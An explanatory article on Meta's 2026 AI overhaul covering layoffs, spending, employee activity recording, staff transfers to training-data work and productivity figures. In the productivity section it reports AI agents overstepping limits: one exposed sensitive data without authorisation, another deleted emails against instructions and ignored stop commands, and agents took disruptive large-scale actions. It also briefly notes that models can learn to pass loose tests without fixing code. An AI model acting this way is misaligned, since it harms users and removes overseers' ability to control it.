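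On 11 August, Manus announced in *A Note to Our Users* (2026) that it would soon be independent again and would delete data that certain users had generated since the day Meta bought it, though they could back up the data and restore it afterwards. Three days later the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *外媒：收购Meta持股，腾讯将成Manus最大股东* (2026), relayed a Nikkei Asia report that Tencent and two investment firms, HSG and ZhenFund, would buy Meta's stake for roughly what Meta had paid. In October Manus's parent company, Butterfly Effect, said it had resumed independent operations and raised more than $500 million from investors, according to AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026), whose title gives the sum in Singapore dollars.

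If those reports are right, Meta roughly got its money back but did not profit from Manus's growth. Manus's annual recurring revenue had reached $400 million to $500 million by June, so the buyers paid four to five times revenue, while Meta had paid twenty times. 凤凰网 notes that Meta's advertising system had contributed to Manus's growth.

Losing Manus probably did limited damage to the Metamate plan. Nothing published links the file search, the coding feature or the memory to Manus, and Meta had other tools for those. It lost a finished agent for making dashboards and microsites, and the help of the people who had built it. Meta could develop a substitute, since AI models in 2026 could easily write a web page from a table of data. But that would take engineers' time, and a close copy of Manus might have caused more trouble with Beijing. Unless Dalton Smith's team had a substitute ready by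 1 June, it would have had to release the new Metamate late or without that feature.

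## Were the job cuts meant to pay for AI?

The job cuts were partly meant to pay for AI, according to Meta, which told staff and investors in April 2026 that layoffs would help offset its AI spending. Cutting about 8,000 jobs in May probably saves the company $3 billion to $4 billion a year, which helps its profits but could pay for only a small part of its data centres. Meta expects its capital expenditure in 2026 to be at least $135 billion.

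### From 20% to 10%

In March 2026 Reuters reported, citing three anonymous sources, that Meta might lay off 20% or more of its staff. Business Chief's *Why Meta May Consider Workforce Cuts Amid AI Push* puts that at about 15,000 people. The cuts would offset the cost of AI infrastructure, and AI would take over more routine tasks, so both explanations for the layoffs were circulating from the start. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesperson, stopped short of denying the story, calling it "speculative reporting about theoretical approaches". Meta has since confirmed that it studied scenarios with much deeper cuts for some teams.

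On 23 April, three days after Bosworth's memo on the Agent Transformation Accelerator, Meta told employees that it would lay off 10% of them, about 8,000 people, on 20 May. It would also leave 6,000 openings unfilled, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Tells Staff It Will Cut 10% of Jobs in Push* (2026). The layoffs and unfilled openings total 14,000 jobs, which is close to the number in the March report, although 6,000 of those jobs were vacant.

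Zuckerberg called off planning for the November wave on the night of 19 May, hours before the first layoffs. Politis reports that he later told the remaining staff he did "not expect other company-wide layoffs this year". That wording does not rule out cuts in individual divisions, or more layoffs in 2027.

Reuters could not establish why Zuckerberg changed his mind. By then employees were in revolt, internal data on AI agents was disappointing and some investors were asking what Meta had to show for its spending, according to *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI*. Any of these could have influenced him, but Reuters presents them as background and doesn't claim that they caused his decision.

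### What Meta was spending

Meta's capital expenditure was $72.2 billion in 2025. In October 2025, Meta warned that growth in this spending would be "notably larger" in 2026, Fortune (2025) reported. It then raised at least one end of its forecast range each time it reported quarterly results. Free cash flow, in the last column, is the cash from running the business that remains after capital expenditure.

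| Date of forecast | Capital expenditure expected in 2026 | Spent in the latest quarter | Free cash flow in that quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | $115–135 billion | | |
| 29 April | $125–145 billion | $19.8 billion | $12.4 billion |
| 29 July | $130–145 billion | $31.1 billion | $0.8 billion |
| 21 October | $135–145 billion | $34.9 billion | −$2.1 billion |

Meta spent $85.8 billion in the first nine months, so its October forecast implies another $49 billion to $59 billion in the last three.

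In April, Meta raised both ends of its spending forecast for the year by $10 billion. Zuckerberg told investors that most of the increase came from higher component prices, particularly for memory chips, according to the call transcript published by Meta (2026). Higher component prices therefore added more than $5 billion to the forecast. The layoffs probably won't save that much in a year.

Meta has given no spending figure for 2027. When an analyst asked in April, Zuckerberg and chief financial officer Susan Li avoided giving a number but hinted at a further rise, according to *Meta’s CFO Says “Our Expectation Is That Compute Will Be Even More* (Bleeker, 2026). In July Li again declined to give an outlook but said Meta's plans were "geared towards maximizing 2026 and 2027 capacity", according to Meta's transcript (2026). By October the company was still working on its 2027 budget and promised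 guidance with its fourth-quarter results, according to AlphaSense's *Meta Platforms Inc Earnings* (2026). Some future spending is already fixed, since new cloud deals and purchase agreements added $107 billion to Meta's contractual commitments in the first quarter of 2026.

### How much did the layoffs save?

Meta's quarterly results don't give the average cost of an employee, so any figure for the saving is an estimate. If each person laid off cost $400,000 to $500,000 a year in salary, bonus, shares and benefits, cutting 8,000 jobs would save $3.2 billion to $4 billion a year. That is 2.5% to 3% of $130 billion, the low end of Meta's July forecast for capital expenditure. At its third-quarter pace, Meta spends the equivalent of that saving on capital expenditure in eight to eleven days.

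The $500,000 assumption can be roughly checked against second-quarter results from Meta (2026). Share-based pay cost the company $13.7 billion in the first half of 2026, a yearly rate of about $350,000 for each of its roughly 77,000 employees, before salary. On that basis $500,000 looks low. But very large awards to a small number of AI researchers raise the average, and those researchers are unlikely to have been among the people Meta laid off. The same calculation for the first half of 2025 gives about $240,000. Adding a guessed $200,000 for salary, bonus and benefits brings the total to $440,000.

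The answer doesn't depend much on the exact figure. At $600,000 each, the saving would be $4.8 billion, still less than 4% of $130 billion. Nor would the larger cuts that Meta considered have changed the picture:

| Cut | Jobs | Yearly saving at $400,000–500,000 each | Share of $130 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| May layoffs | 8,000 | $3.2–4.0 billion | 2.5–3.1% |
| May layoffs plus unfilled openings | 14,000 | $5.6–7.0 billion | 4.3–5.4% |
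| 20% of staff, as reported in March | 15,600 | $6.2–7.8 billion | 4.8–6.0% |
| 25% of staff, in line with one HR executive's projection | 19,500 | $7.8–9.8 billion | 6.0–7.5% |

The last two rows start from the 77,986 employees Meta had at the end of March, according to interactive investor's *ii view* (2026). The saving on unfilled openings is the least certain, because Meta might never have filled all of them.

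Very little of the saving came in 2026. Meta recorded $1.18 billion in severance costs, or almost $150,000 per person, equal to about four months of savings. Its count of 75,472 employees at the end of June still included the 8,000 people, most of whom it expected to leave that count by the end of September. If they left the payroll at the start of August on average, Meta would save between $150 million and $490 million in 2026 after subtracting severance costs.

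The cash saving is smaller still because Meta pays employees partly in shares, which count as an expense but don't use cash that could have gone to chips. If shares made up half the cost of each laid-off employee, the yearly cash saving falls to between $1.6 billion and $2 billion. That estimate is slightly too low, because Meta pays taxes in cash when employees receive their shares. Those payments came to $8.7 billion in the first half of 2026.

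### What did pay for the data centres?

Most of the money came from Meta's existing business, which is overwhelmingly advertising. That business generated $64.1 billion in cash in the first half of 2026, while capital expenditure was $50.9 billion. Meta also borrowed $24.9 billion in the second quarter. It bought back no shares in the first half, compared with $22.9 billion of buybacks in the same period of 2025. Stopping buybacks therefore freed more than five times as much cash in six months as the layoffs could save in a year. In July, Meta added a joint venture with the investment firm BlackRock to develop a data centre in Texas.

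On the April call, Li said that "a leaner operating model" would let Meta move faster "while also helping to offset the substantial investments we're making", which is a more modest claim than saying the layoffs pay for AI.

That is a reasonable description if "offset" refers to profit. Capital expenditure reduces profit gradually, because Meta spreads the price of a server over the years it expects to use it, recording a yearly expense called depreciation. Meta's depreciation and amortisation (the same kind of charge for assets such as patents) rose from $8.2 billion in the first half of 2025 to $12.4 billion in the first half of 2026, an increase of about $8 billion at a yearly rate. A saving of $3.2 billion to $4 billion would cover 40% to 50% of that. Meta had also told investors to expect a higher operating profit in 2026 than in 2025, so a few billion dollars of lower costs had some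 value. The saving will cover a smaller share of the increase over time, because it will stay about the same while depreciation keeps rising as Meta starts to use what it bought in 2026.

### Did the cuts reassure investors?

Investors had known about the layoffs for almost a week when Meta raised its spending forecast on 29 April, but the shares still fell more than 6% in after-hours trading, according to WTOP (2026). They closed nearly 9% down the next day. Fortune (2026) attributed the fall partly to AI spending and partly to a drop of 20 million in Meta's user numbers.

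Investors mainly wanted to know what the spending would earn. On the July call, Brian Nowak, an analyst at Morgan Stanley, asked which new products would be first to show a "quantifiable material ROIC". ROIC is return on invested capital, the yearly profit from an investment as a percentage of its cost. To earn 10% on $140 billion, for example, Meta would need $14 billion a year in extra profit, and cutting 8,000 jobs contributes little toward that. Zuckerberg didn't name a product but said he expected "meaningful growth in all of these areas". Sharma and Kyal (2026), in *Meta postQ*, credited AI with improving Meta's advertising business but found that the cost of AI was reducing profitability.

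Investors reacted better to the third-quarter results. Meta (2026) reported revenue of $64.6 billion, up 26%, and the shares rose about 5%. Operating profit fell 37% to $13 billion because of a $9.9 billion legal charge, mostly for a settlement with US states over young people's safety. Without the charge it would have risen 11%. Euronews' *Meta shares jump 5% as AI investments fuel revenue growth* (2026) reports that net profit more than tripled and that the results added to confidence in the AI spending. The rise in net profit is weak evidence for that confidence, because a tax charge of almost $16 billion had reduced the previous year's figure. Revenue is better evidence, since it was $13.4 billion higher than a year earlier, whereas the layoffs save at most about $1 billion a quarter.

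Melissa Otto of S&P Global wrote just before the results that investors still wanted clarity on how the spending would turn into shareholder returns (quoted in Gerut, 2026, *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*).

### Or were smaller teams the point?

Meta could have saved money without creating pods or "builders", which suggests that cutting costs was not its only aim. Zuckerberg had been arguing for smaller teams since January, when he told investors that "a single very talented person" could now finish projects that once took a big team, according to Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data*. In April he spoke of "streamlining our teams so they aren't bigger than they need to be". Meta later described cost-cutting as only one of Project OT's aims.

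Changes in pay also point to a redesign, with Meta spending more on fewer, more expensive employees. Share-based pay was $4.7 billion higher in the first half of 2026 than in the first half of 2025, although the number of employees fell by 1%. That six-month increase is larger than a full year's savings from the May layoffs. Li attributed the growth in pay to new technical hires, especially AI specialists.

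But a redesign doesn't require layoffs. A round 10% cut, announced four weeks ahead, looks more like a budget target than the total number of jobs that many separate teams had decided they didn't need.

Meta may also have wanted to cut jobs for reasons unrelated to AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in February 2026 that some companies were "blaming AI for layoffs that they would otherwise do". Meta cut 21,000 jobs in 2022 and 2023, before it had capable agents or a spending plan on this scale, and another 5% of its staff in 2025 for poor performance. It hired heavily in between. Platformer calculated that the 2026 layoffs would bring its headcount back to just above the level at the end of 2023.

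The cancelled November wave is the best reason to doubt that Meta cut jobs mainly to raise cash. If that wave had brought the total to 25% of staff, it would have saved a further $4.6 billion to $5.8 billion a year on the same assumptions. Zuckerberg gave up those savings in May, when Meta was already planning to spend at least $125 billion, and Meta has since raised the low end of its forecast by another $10 billion. The cancellation is easier to explain if the cuts were part of a redesign that depended on better AI agents than Meta had, but also if Meta feared losing employees it wanted to keep.

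## Why did Meta employees object?

Meta employees objected to the layoffs, to software that recorded how they used their computers, and to compulsory transfers into work that many engineers considered beneath them. They also suspected that the software and the transfers were meant to train AI agents that would take their jobs. Internal documents that Reuters described in August show that this suspicion was broadly correct.

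### What did Meta record?

On 21 April 2026, the day after Bosworth's memo on the Agent Transformation Accelerator, a Meta research scientist announced the Model Capability Initiative (MCI) to colleagues. Allwork.Space reports that the software would log mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes on US-based employees' computers while they used certain work-related programs and websites. It would also take occasional snapshots of their screens. The scientist wrote that staff could improve Meta's models "simply by doing their daily work".

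Meta wanted the recordings because its models still struggled with some simple computer tasks, such as choosing from dropdown menus and using keyboard shortcuts. Models learn largely from text, and a finished document doesn't show which menus its author opened. In a 2024 interview quoted by Platformer, before he joined Meta, Alexandr Wang complained that there was "no pool of really valuable agent data that's just sitting around".

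Meta hasn't explained how it planned to train on the recordings. Developers usually turn each recording into many pairs of a screen picture and the person's next action, then train a model to predict the action from the picture. The pictures are essential because the same click can send an email or delete it, depending on what is on the screen.

Employees worried about what else the software would pick up. Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) mentions passwords, immigration documents and credit card details. Software that logs keystrokes will capture a typed password unless someone configures it not to. Andy Stone, the Meta spokesperson, said that safeguards protected "sensitive content" but did not say which data they excluded.

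Bosworth's answers to staff, which Platformer took from screenshots of internal discussions, probably strengthened their objections. One employee asked about personal information in Gmail, which the software was allowed to observe. Bosworth replied that "it may be best not to check personal email on your work computer". Another asked what kind of privacy review the project had gone through, and Bosworth answered "the usual kind?" When someone asked how to opt out, he replied that "there is no opt out on your work provided laptop".

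Stone also promised that Meta would use the data only to train models and not to assess anyone's performance. No published evidence shows that Meta broke that promise. But employees had no way to check whether Meta kept it, and two days later the company announced that it would lay off a tenth of its workforce. Some managers at Reality Labs were already relying on AI-generated reports about their staff. According to The Next Web, twenty-six employees have since sued Meta, claiming that its AI systems targeted workers on medical leave for the layoffs.

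The recording did not cover staff in Europe. According to Platformer, this was because European privacy laws and worker protections prevent such invasive tracking. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a company needs a legal basis for collecting personal data, and regulators rarely accept employees' consent as one, because few people feel free to refuse their employer. A programme with no opt-out would have been even harder to defend.

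On 12 May, employees left flyers against the software in meeting rooms, on vending machines and on toilet paper dispensers at several US offices (Paul, 2026, *Meta employees launch protest against mouse-tracking tech at US offices*). A petition to scrap MCI eventually gathered more than 1,800 signatures, only about 2% of Meta's workforce, though people who dislike a policy often don't sign anything against it.

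### From building products to writing puzzles

The transfers affected more people's daily work than the recording did. On 18 May Janelle Gale, the chief people officer, told staff that 7,000 employees would move into several new groups working on AI products, according to Bloomberg. The Next Web's *‘It’s literally the gulag’* puts the size of Applied AI Engineering, the unit under Maher Saba, at 6,500.

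Both figures can be right. Gale was counting people who would move into several groups, whereas 6,500 is the size of one unit, which had been growing since March. Many people are probably in both counts, so adding them would be a mistake, but Meta has published no breakdown. Sinkewicz (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg admits Meta has 'made mistakes'*, reported that the overhaul would ultimately affect about 20% of employees. The 8,000 layoffs and 7,000 transfers come to 19% of Meta's March workforce, so the 7,000 may cover most of the transfers.

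Many of the reassigned engineers spent their days writing software puzzles that Meta used as training data. A puzzle typically has a program with something broken or missing, an instruction to fix it and a set of automatic tests. A model attempts it many times, and training reinforces the attempts that pass. Writing a good puzzle takes some skill, because a model can learn to pass loose tests without fixing the program. But The Next Web reports that many engineers called the work rote in internal posts.

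The work also lowered engineers' status, because technology companies have mostly given data labelling (preparing or marking examples for a model to learn from) to contractors on much worse terms. In *Why is Meta destroying its engineering organization?*, published in his newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer, Gergely Orosz (2026) writes that until about April, Meta's engineers had been free to do good work and to balance business interests against sound engineering. He says they felt they were "working inside a profit center", meaning a part of the company that earns its money. An engineer who improves Instagram can point to a feature that people use, while one who writes puzzles is one of thousands contributing to a model that may not improve.

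Meta deliberately picked engineers it considered "strong" for the unit, according to Allwork.Space. This makes sense for training, since a model learns more from well-made examples, but it meant that engineers were moved out of their old jobs partly because they did them well.

Tech Brew reports that many of them called themselves "draftees" and that one called the unit "literally the gulag". Another employee interrupted a company-wide livestream to insult an executive. The gulag remark and the interruption are the most quoted details of the revolt, but each came from a single person, so "draftees" is probably a better guide to the general complaint. Saba had started by asking for volunteers, so some people may have been content to do this work if they could choose it.

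### Were they training their own replacements?

In Britain, where Meta wasn't recording anyone, some employees began organising with a trade union, United Tech and Allied Workers. Eleanor Payne, one of the union's organisers, said staff were being "forced to train the inefficient systems being positioned to replace them" (Paul, 2026, *Meta employees protest mouse tracking software amid growing unrest*). In the United States, employees replied to executives' posts with pictures of elephants, according to The Next Web, presumably a reference to the phrase "the elephant in the room".

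Executives were vaguer in public and in private. Politis reports that one talking-points document told senior managers to prepare staff for roles that would "evolve" because of AI. Bosworth had been more open in April, when he told staff he wanted agents to do most of the work and learn from employees' corrections.

*Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* reports that the planning documents went further than either, with AI taking over much of the daily work and fewer people overseeing it. Project OT also moved staff into producing training data. Some employees thought Meta wanted them to teach agents to do their work so that it would need fewer of them, and they were right about the direction of the plan.

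No one had yet lost a job because of the recordings. Meta started MCI only four weeks before the May layoffs, which is very little time to collect the data, train a model, build agents on it and test whether they could do 8,000 people's work. Meta hasn't said whether it used the recordings to train a model.

*Meta executive admits atrocious AI rollout* reports that Bosworth later told staff Meta didn't see AI as a total replacement for human labour, but that he also warned them, "AI won't take your job, but someone who knows AI might." Ruling out total replacement is consistent with the documents, because a team cut by 60% would still employ people.

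### How far did morale fall?

Meta runs an employee survey called Pulse twice a year. In 2026, favourable sentiment fell from 74% to 55% between one survey and the next, according to The Next Web.

It is less clear what employees stopped being favourable about, because the questions behind the score aren't public. *Does Facebook Make the World Better?*, by Varnham O'Regan and Toonkel, reported that half of employees said the company made the world better in an edition of the survey from around the time Facebook renamed itself Meta. Pulse has therefore asked about the company's effect on society and, presumably, about work and management. The 55% doesn't mean that 55% of staff approved of the AI reorganisation, or that 45% opposed it.

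The layoffs alone could explain much of the fall, because employees had been wondering since March who would lose their jobs. Frequent changes of manager and cuts to perks may also have contributed, since Bosworth later promised to address both.

Meta could probably separate some of these causes by comparing survey scores between groups. It recorded only US employees, so a much larger fall in scores in the US than in Europe would suggest that MCI was a cause. A larger fall among the transferred engineers than among their former teammates would suggest that the transfers were. But Meta declined to comment on the internal data, and nobody has published scores by country or by unit. The survey is good evidence that morale fell sharply, but without those scores it is hard to tell how much each grievance contributed.

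### What did Meta concede?

Meta first made concessions on the recording. On 2 June, Bloomberg's *Meta Rolls Back Parts of Employee Tracking Tool* (2026) cited a report that employees could now pause the software for 30 minutes at a time, and that some could request an exemption. According to heise's *After protests*, exemptions were for people who handled sensitive content, feared the software would slow their home internet connection, or worked in the field with limited access to power. Employees had complained that it used a lot of data and battery. Meta also said it would summarise what people did instead of recording their exact words, and that only a few engineers could see the raw data.

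Employees had to remember to use the pause before opening anything private. Campaigners against MCI rejected the changes and demanded that Meta "scrap MCI entirely, immediately, forever".

Zuckerberg admitted around 12 June that Meta had "made mistakes" in the overhaul. On 15 June, two days before Dalton Smith announced that she was leaving, Bosworth wrote in a memo that Meta had done an "atrocious job" of introducing the reorganisation. IBTimes UK's *'The Vibes Are Off'* reports that he also said morale was close to its lowest point in 20 years. His criticism was mainly of how Meta had explained and carried out the changes. Tech Brew's *Meta’s move-fast-and-break-morale era* notes that the company largely stood by the changes themselves.

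Some of Bosworth's remedies were small, such as more hackathons, optional AI coaching and bigger budgets for travel, events and office snacks. His promise to limit managers to about 20 direct reports was more substantial, because it in effect gave up part of the flat structure that the reorganisation was supposed to create. Meta had set up Applied AI Engineering with up to 50 employees per manager. Moving from 50 to 20 would raise the number of managers needed for a unit of 6,500 people from 130 to 325.

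Saba told people who felt they had been forced into Applied AI that they could apply for other jobs at Meta. This was weaker than a right to return, because they would need a vacancy, and Meta had decided in April to leave 6,000 openings unfilled. Politis reports that Meta later let some reassigned engineers return to their old teams, but the company hasn't said how many did.

Meta paused the recording on 22 June after one of its engineers discovered that MCI data, including private conversations, was accessible across the company, according to Business Standard. The protests weren't the immediate cause. Washenko (2026), in *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program*, reported the pause the same day. *Meta Pauses AI Employee Monitoring Program After Internal Data Leak* (OECD, 2026), an entry in an AI incident database, adds keystrokes and performance metrics to the exposed data, but its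 summary is AI-generated, so those details need better support.

The discovery was very damaging even without them. Three weeks earlier, Meta had assured staff that strict controls let only a few engineers see the raw data. Employees who had worried about sensitive information were right, and the people who could see it included their own colleagues.

Meta had not resumed the recording by mid-September, when Business Standard reported that the company still described MCI as suspended, not cancelled. It is unclear whether the recording has resumed since. Meta indicated that participation would be optional if the programme came back, which would give employees the choice Bosworth had refused them in April. This suggests that Meta no longer thinks it needs recordings from everyone, or no longer thinks they justify a dispute with employees.

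## Did AI agents make Meta more productive?

AI agents probably made Meta more productive, but by much less than the growth in its code suggests. In June 2026, Meta's internal data showed that the number of code changes to its internal systems had more than tripled in a year, while changes that reached users had grown by about a third. Serious incidents had also become more common, and staff were spending much more time on them. Reuters published these figures in August, and Meta declined to comment. Nobody has published newer figures.

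### What the four figures count

Two of the figures come from an internal post that Bosworth wrote in early June. The Next Web reports that code changes to internal platforms and infrastructure had risen 220% from a year earlier, and changes that reached users as new or upgraded features had risen 36%. A code change is a set of edits, from one line to thousands, that an engineer or agent submits together. Internal platforms and infrastructure are the systems that Meta's engineers use to build and run its apps, such as testing software and databases.

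Major technical and security incidents, including service disruptions and possible data leaks, rose 40% from the previous year, and the time staff spent resolving them rose 70%. These figures come from other internal posts, according to *220 Prozent mehr Code, 36 Prozent mehr Features* (Cornelißen, 2026), a German analysis of the Reuters investigation. The published accounts don't give the exact months, so the figures may not cover the same period as Bosworth's.

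In the table, each measure starts at 100 a year earlier. The last two columns compare each measure's growth with the growth in code changes, and a number above 100 means the measure grew faster.

| Measure | Index after a year | Relative to internal changes | Relative to user-facing changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code changes to internal platforms and infrastructure | 320 | 100 | 235 |
| Changes that reached users | 136 | 43 | 100 |
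| Major incidents | 140 | 44 | 103 |
| Staff time spent resolving incidents | 170 | 53 | 125 |

Incidents grew much more slowly than internal code, so Meta had 56% fewer incidents per internal change. If every change carries some risk of breaking something, the average change had become safer, perhaps because agents submit many small ones. But incidents grew about as fast as the improvements that users received, and staff spent 25% more time on incidents per improvement than a year before.

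These ratios compare growth only. Meta has not published the counts behind them, so outsiders cannot calculate how many incidents it had per thousand changes or how much its total output grew. If internal changes made up 10% of all changes a year earlier and user-facing changes the rest, the total would have risen 54%. If each made up half, it would have risen 128%.

The two counts of changes may also cover different work. Cornelißen treats the gap between them as work that stalled before reaching users, but some internal changes, such as those to a testing tool, are never meant to reach users. Meta was also rebuilding internal software, including Metamate, for agents during these months, so internal changes would probably have risen even if agents had contributed nothing to Instagram.

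TechSpot describes the 36% as growth in the number of features, whereas the other accounts describe it as growth in the number of changes. One feature can take dozens of changes, so the two might have grown at different rates.

### Why did code grow faster than features?

Writing code is only part of releasing a feature. Someone has to decide what to build, design it, review and test the code, and usually try the feature on a small share of users. Suppose a feature takes 100 hours of work, 40 of them spent writing code. If agents make the writing 3.2 times as fast, those 40 hours shrink to 12.5 and the feature takes 72.5 hours. The same team can then release 38% more features, which is close to what Meta measured.

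The 40 hours are invented, and the 3.2 comes from the growth in internal code, so the match proves nothing about Meta. The example still shows how a huge increase in code can produce a modest increase in features without anyone wasting effort. Even if agents wrote all the code instantly, the feature would take 60 hours, and the team's output would rise by only 67%. Project OT's most drastic scenarios required a rise of 150%, so agents would also have to speed up the design, reviewing and testing.

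Some of the extra code may also have been unnecessary. Sharma, writing for the site SightsIn Plus, describes internal documents from March 2026 that set targets for AI use. In the organisation responsible for Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, 65% of engineers were supposed to write at least 75% of their submitted code with AI assistance in the first half of the year. Such a target rewards engineers for using agents whether or not the result is useful. It applies to the share of code written with AI rather than the amount, but the easiest way to raise the share is to have an agent write more.

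The 30% rise in output per engineer that Susan Li reported in January is much closer to the 36% than to the 220%. Axios' *Zuck's vision for an AI-powered workforce* (2026) reports that Li attributed the rise largely to AI coding agents. The 80% gain among the heaviest users is a poor estimate of what everyone else could achieve, because people whose work suits agents are more likely to use them heavily.

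Li's 30% and Bosworth's 36% cover different periods, and Li's measure of "output" isn't public. But Meta had nearly as many employees in mid-2026 as a year earlier, so growth in total output should be roughly the same as growth per person. Both figures are consistent with a productivity gain of about a third. That would be very large, since productivity across a whole economy rarely grows by more than a few per cent a year. Some of the gain may not have come from agents, because Meta was also changing its teams and priorities.

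A gain of that size was too small for Project OT. If each person produces 36% more, 7.4 people can do the work of ten, which allows a cut of 26%. If code changes were a good measure of output, 3.1 people could do it, and a 60% cut would still leave more people than needed. No published document shows that Meta's planners used the number of code changes in this way, but the plan works only by that measure.

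Cornelißen credits Meta with spotting the problem in its own data and cancelling the second wave of layoffs because of it. That is possible, since other internal data on agents was already disappointing by then, but Bosworth wrote his post about two weeks after the cancellation.

### What caused the extra incidents?

Meta's infrastructure teams reported "reliability warning signs" in March 2026 and linked them to the growing amount of AI-generated code. This is the best evidence that such code was part of the problem, because it came from the people who keep Meta's systems running. The warning signs also appeared before the compulsory transfers of engineers began in April and before the May layoffs, so neither can explain them.

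More code can cause more failures even if each piece is as good as before. Reviewers have more to read, and changes that are harmless on their own can conflict when engineers release them close together. AI-written code can also be harder to repair if nobody at the company has thought through how it works.

An internal post in April warned of a different danger, that AI agents without enough oversight were taking "large-scale, disruptive actions that humans are unlikely to execute". For example, an engineer deleting 10,000 old files will probably check a few first and ask a colleague about the rest, but an agent with the same permissions can delete them all in seconds. Better code review wouldn't prevent this, because the agent does the damage directly, through the access Meta has given it. Meta would need to restrict what agents can do, or require a person to approve any action above a certain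 size.

Meta had already experienced a serious incident with an agent in March. OECD's *Meta AI Agent Causes Unauthorized Data Exposure in Sev 1 Security Incident* (2026), an entry in an incident database, describes an agent that acted without authorisation and exposed sensitive data. According to The Decoder, Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating. A spokesperson said nobody had misused user data and there was no evidence that anyone had exploited the access.

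The Decoder also reports that in February, Summer Yue, head of safety in Meta's AI division, described an earlier, smaller incident in which an agent built with the software OpenClaw deleted emails despite clear instructions not to, and then ignored commands to stop. Amazon Web Services had similar trouble in December 2025, when code changes driven by an agent contributed to a 13-hour outage of one tool.

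The loss of experienced engineers is a separate possible cause. Gergely writes that Meta laid off about 10% of its engineers in May and, at around the same time, reassigned a further 20% to 30% of its infrastructure and product teams to produce AI training data. He links that period to low morale and a series of embarrassing outages. TechSpot also reports that some engineering units had shrunk by as much as 30% by the end of May.

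Engineers who have worked on a system for years can often guess where a fault is, so losing them should make incidents longer as well as more frequent. On Meta's figures, the average incident took 21% more staff time than a year earlier, since total staff time spent on incidents rose 70% and the number of incidents rose 40%. But AI-written code that is harder to repair, or more severe incidents, could also explain the increase. Most of the departures came in April and May, so they can have affected only the last few weeks of a yearly comparison that ended around June.

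Meta probably knows more about the causes than it has disclosed, because large internet companies usually write a review after each serious incident. Without those reviews, outsiders can't tell how much of the 40% rise came from AI-written code, agents that misused their access, or missing engineers.

In June, hackers exploited Meta's new AI customer support tool to gain access to high-profile Instagram accounts, including the dormant page of the Obama White House. The tool dealt directly with customers, whereas the problems reported in March concerned code that AI had written for Meta's engineers. Cornelißen nevertheless treats the takeovers as the moment when those problems became visible to the public.

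A support service for people locked out of their accounts has to distinguish owners from impostors, and this one failed to. It would have been just as unsafe if people had written all its code. The takeovers are good evidence that Meta released an AI product without adequate safeguards, which may reflect the same hurry as the reorganisation. But they are weak evidence about whether agents made its engineers more productive.

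The incidents reduce the value of the productivity gain. Cornelißen argues that companies should count the time spent on them when they calculate what AI has saved. That is sensible, although the 36% already reflects part of that time, because engineers released those changes in the time they had left after dealing with incidents. It doesn't reflect the harm to users who couldn't reach an app or lost control of an account.

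### Did agents improve as Zuckerberg forecast?

Zuckerberg told employees at a town hall on 2 July that the development of agents "hasn't really accelerated in the way that we expected" over at least the previous four months, according to a recording heard by Reuters. He said Meta's bets on its new structure "haven't come to fruition yet", as reported in *Meta's Zuckerberg says AI agent tech progressing slower than expected* (2026), Aaj TV's reprint of the Reuters story. He also admitted that executives had miscalculated the timing of the changes.

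This admission was narrower than many headlines suggested. Agents that complete 40% of a set of tasks in March, 45% in April and 50% in May are improving steadily without accelerating. A company that expected each month's gain to be larger than the last will still have too few people.

Meta seems to have made that kind of bet. Zuckerberg said that when planning began in January and February, executives were "super optimistic" about tools such as Anthropic's Claude Code. His "top people" worried that Meta would adapt too slowly, so they planned smaller teams around agents they expected to have later in the year.

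Meta had only just begun its own efforts to improve its agents. It had paused its recording of employees' computer use after a data exposure. At the same town hall, Bosworth said a review of the exposure indicated that no employee data had been used to train AI. If that covers everything the software collected, the recordings had not yet improved any agent. However, TechSpot reports that, according to Meta, data from the Applied AI Engineering unit, where the reassigned engineers worked, helped train a model that the company released in July.

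Zuckerberg expected Meta to start seeing more significant benefits from its AI investments within three to six months, or between early October 2026 and early January 2027. He didn't say how he would measure those benefits. "AI investments" covers much more than agents for employees, including the systems that choose which advertisements people see.

Bosworth was already talking as if agents were saving time. At a question-and-answer session in July, reported in August, an employee asked whether the gains from AI could bring back "Meta Days", a cancelled programme of extra days off. *Meta's CTO told employees to stop asking for more time off* (Stan, 2026) quotes Bosworth calling the question "very dumb" and saying he hoped people would use the time to do "even more and cooler stuff" for users. He later apologised for his tone. "I get an extra hour," he said of his own work. Saving an hour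 in an eight-hour day would be a 14% productivity gain, but he offered the hour as an example and gave no figures for the company.

Meta's more formal defence, in its response to the Reuters investigation, was that the planning had led it to move thousands of employees to "priority work" on new teams. This responds to the charge that the plan failed, but it doesn't address the figures on code and incidents.

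The first evidence from within the forecast period came in October, when Meta announced its third-quarter results and quoted Zuckerberg as saying that "our investments are paying off" and that the company was "seeing velocity across the board". Meta had also launched the AI models Muse and Muse Wonder. Zuckerberg called Muse Wonder the company's first frontier model, meaning one that competes with the most capable in the world. There is good reason to expect agents built on a better model to work better.

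Meta's financial results are weak evidence of whether AI agents made it more productive. Revenue rose, but it could have risen for many reasons unrelated to agents. Costs rose 68%, or 36% excluding a large legal charge, and much of that increase came from AI infrastructure and pay. Revenue per employee is also a poor measure, because it rises when a company lays people off and keeps its customers.

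Meta offered a more direct example on 15 October. *How Meta Built Forum With AI-Native Engineering* (Guo, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company's engineers adopted a new way of working to build Forum, an app for conversations in Facebook groups. This supports Meta's claim that small teams with AI tools can produce real products as well as prototypes. But Meta chose the example. A new app is also an easy case for agents because it has little old code to break and few users who depend on it, whereas most of Meta's engineers maintain products that are ten or twenty years old.

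In early December, with about a month of the forecast period left, it was still unclear whether Zuckerberg's forecast would prove right. His October statement was favourable, but he was assessing his own forecast. Bosworth's figures are not evidence against the forecast, because they describe the agents Meta had before June, and it now has better ones.

The Next Web's proposed test, whether the number of new features ever catches up with the amount of code, is too strict because much internal code is never meant to become a feature. A fairer test would be whether user-facing changes have kept growing by at least a third a year since the May layoffs while the time spent on incidents has fallen. Meta collected both figures in the spring and could publish updated ones.

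## Why did she leave?

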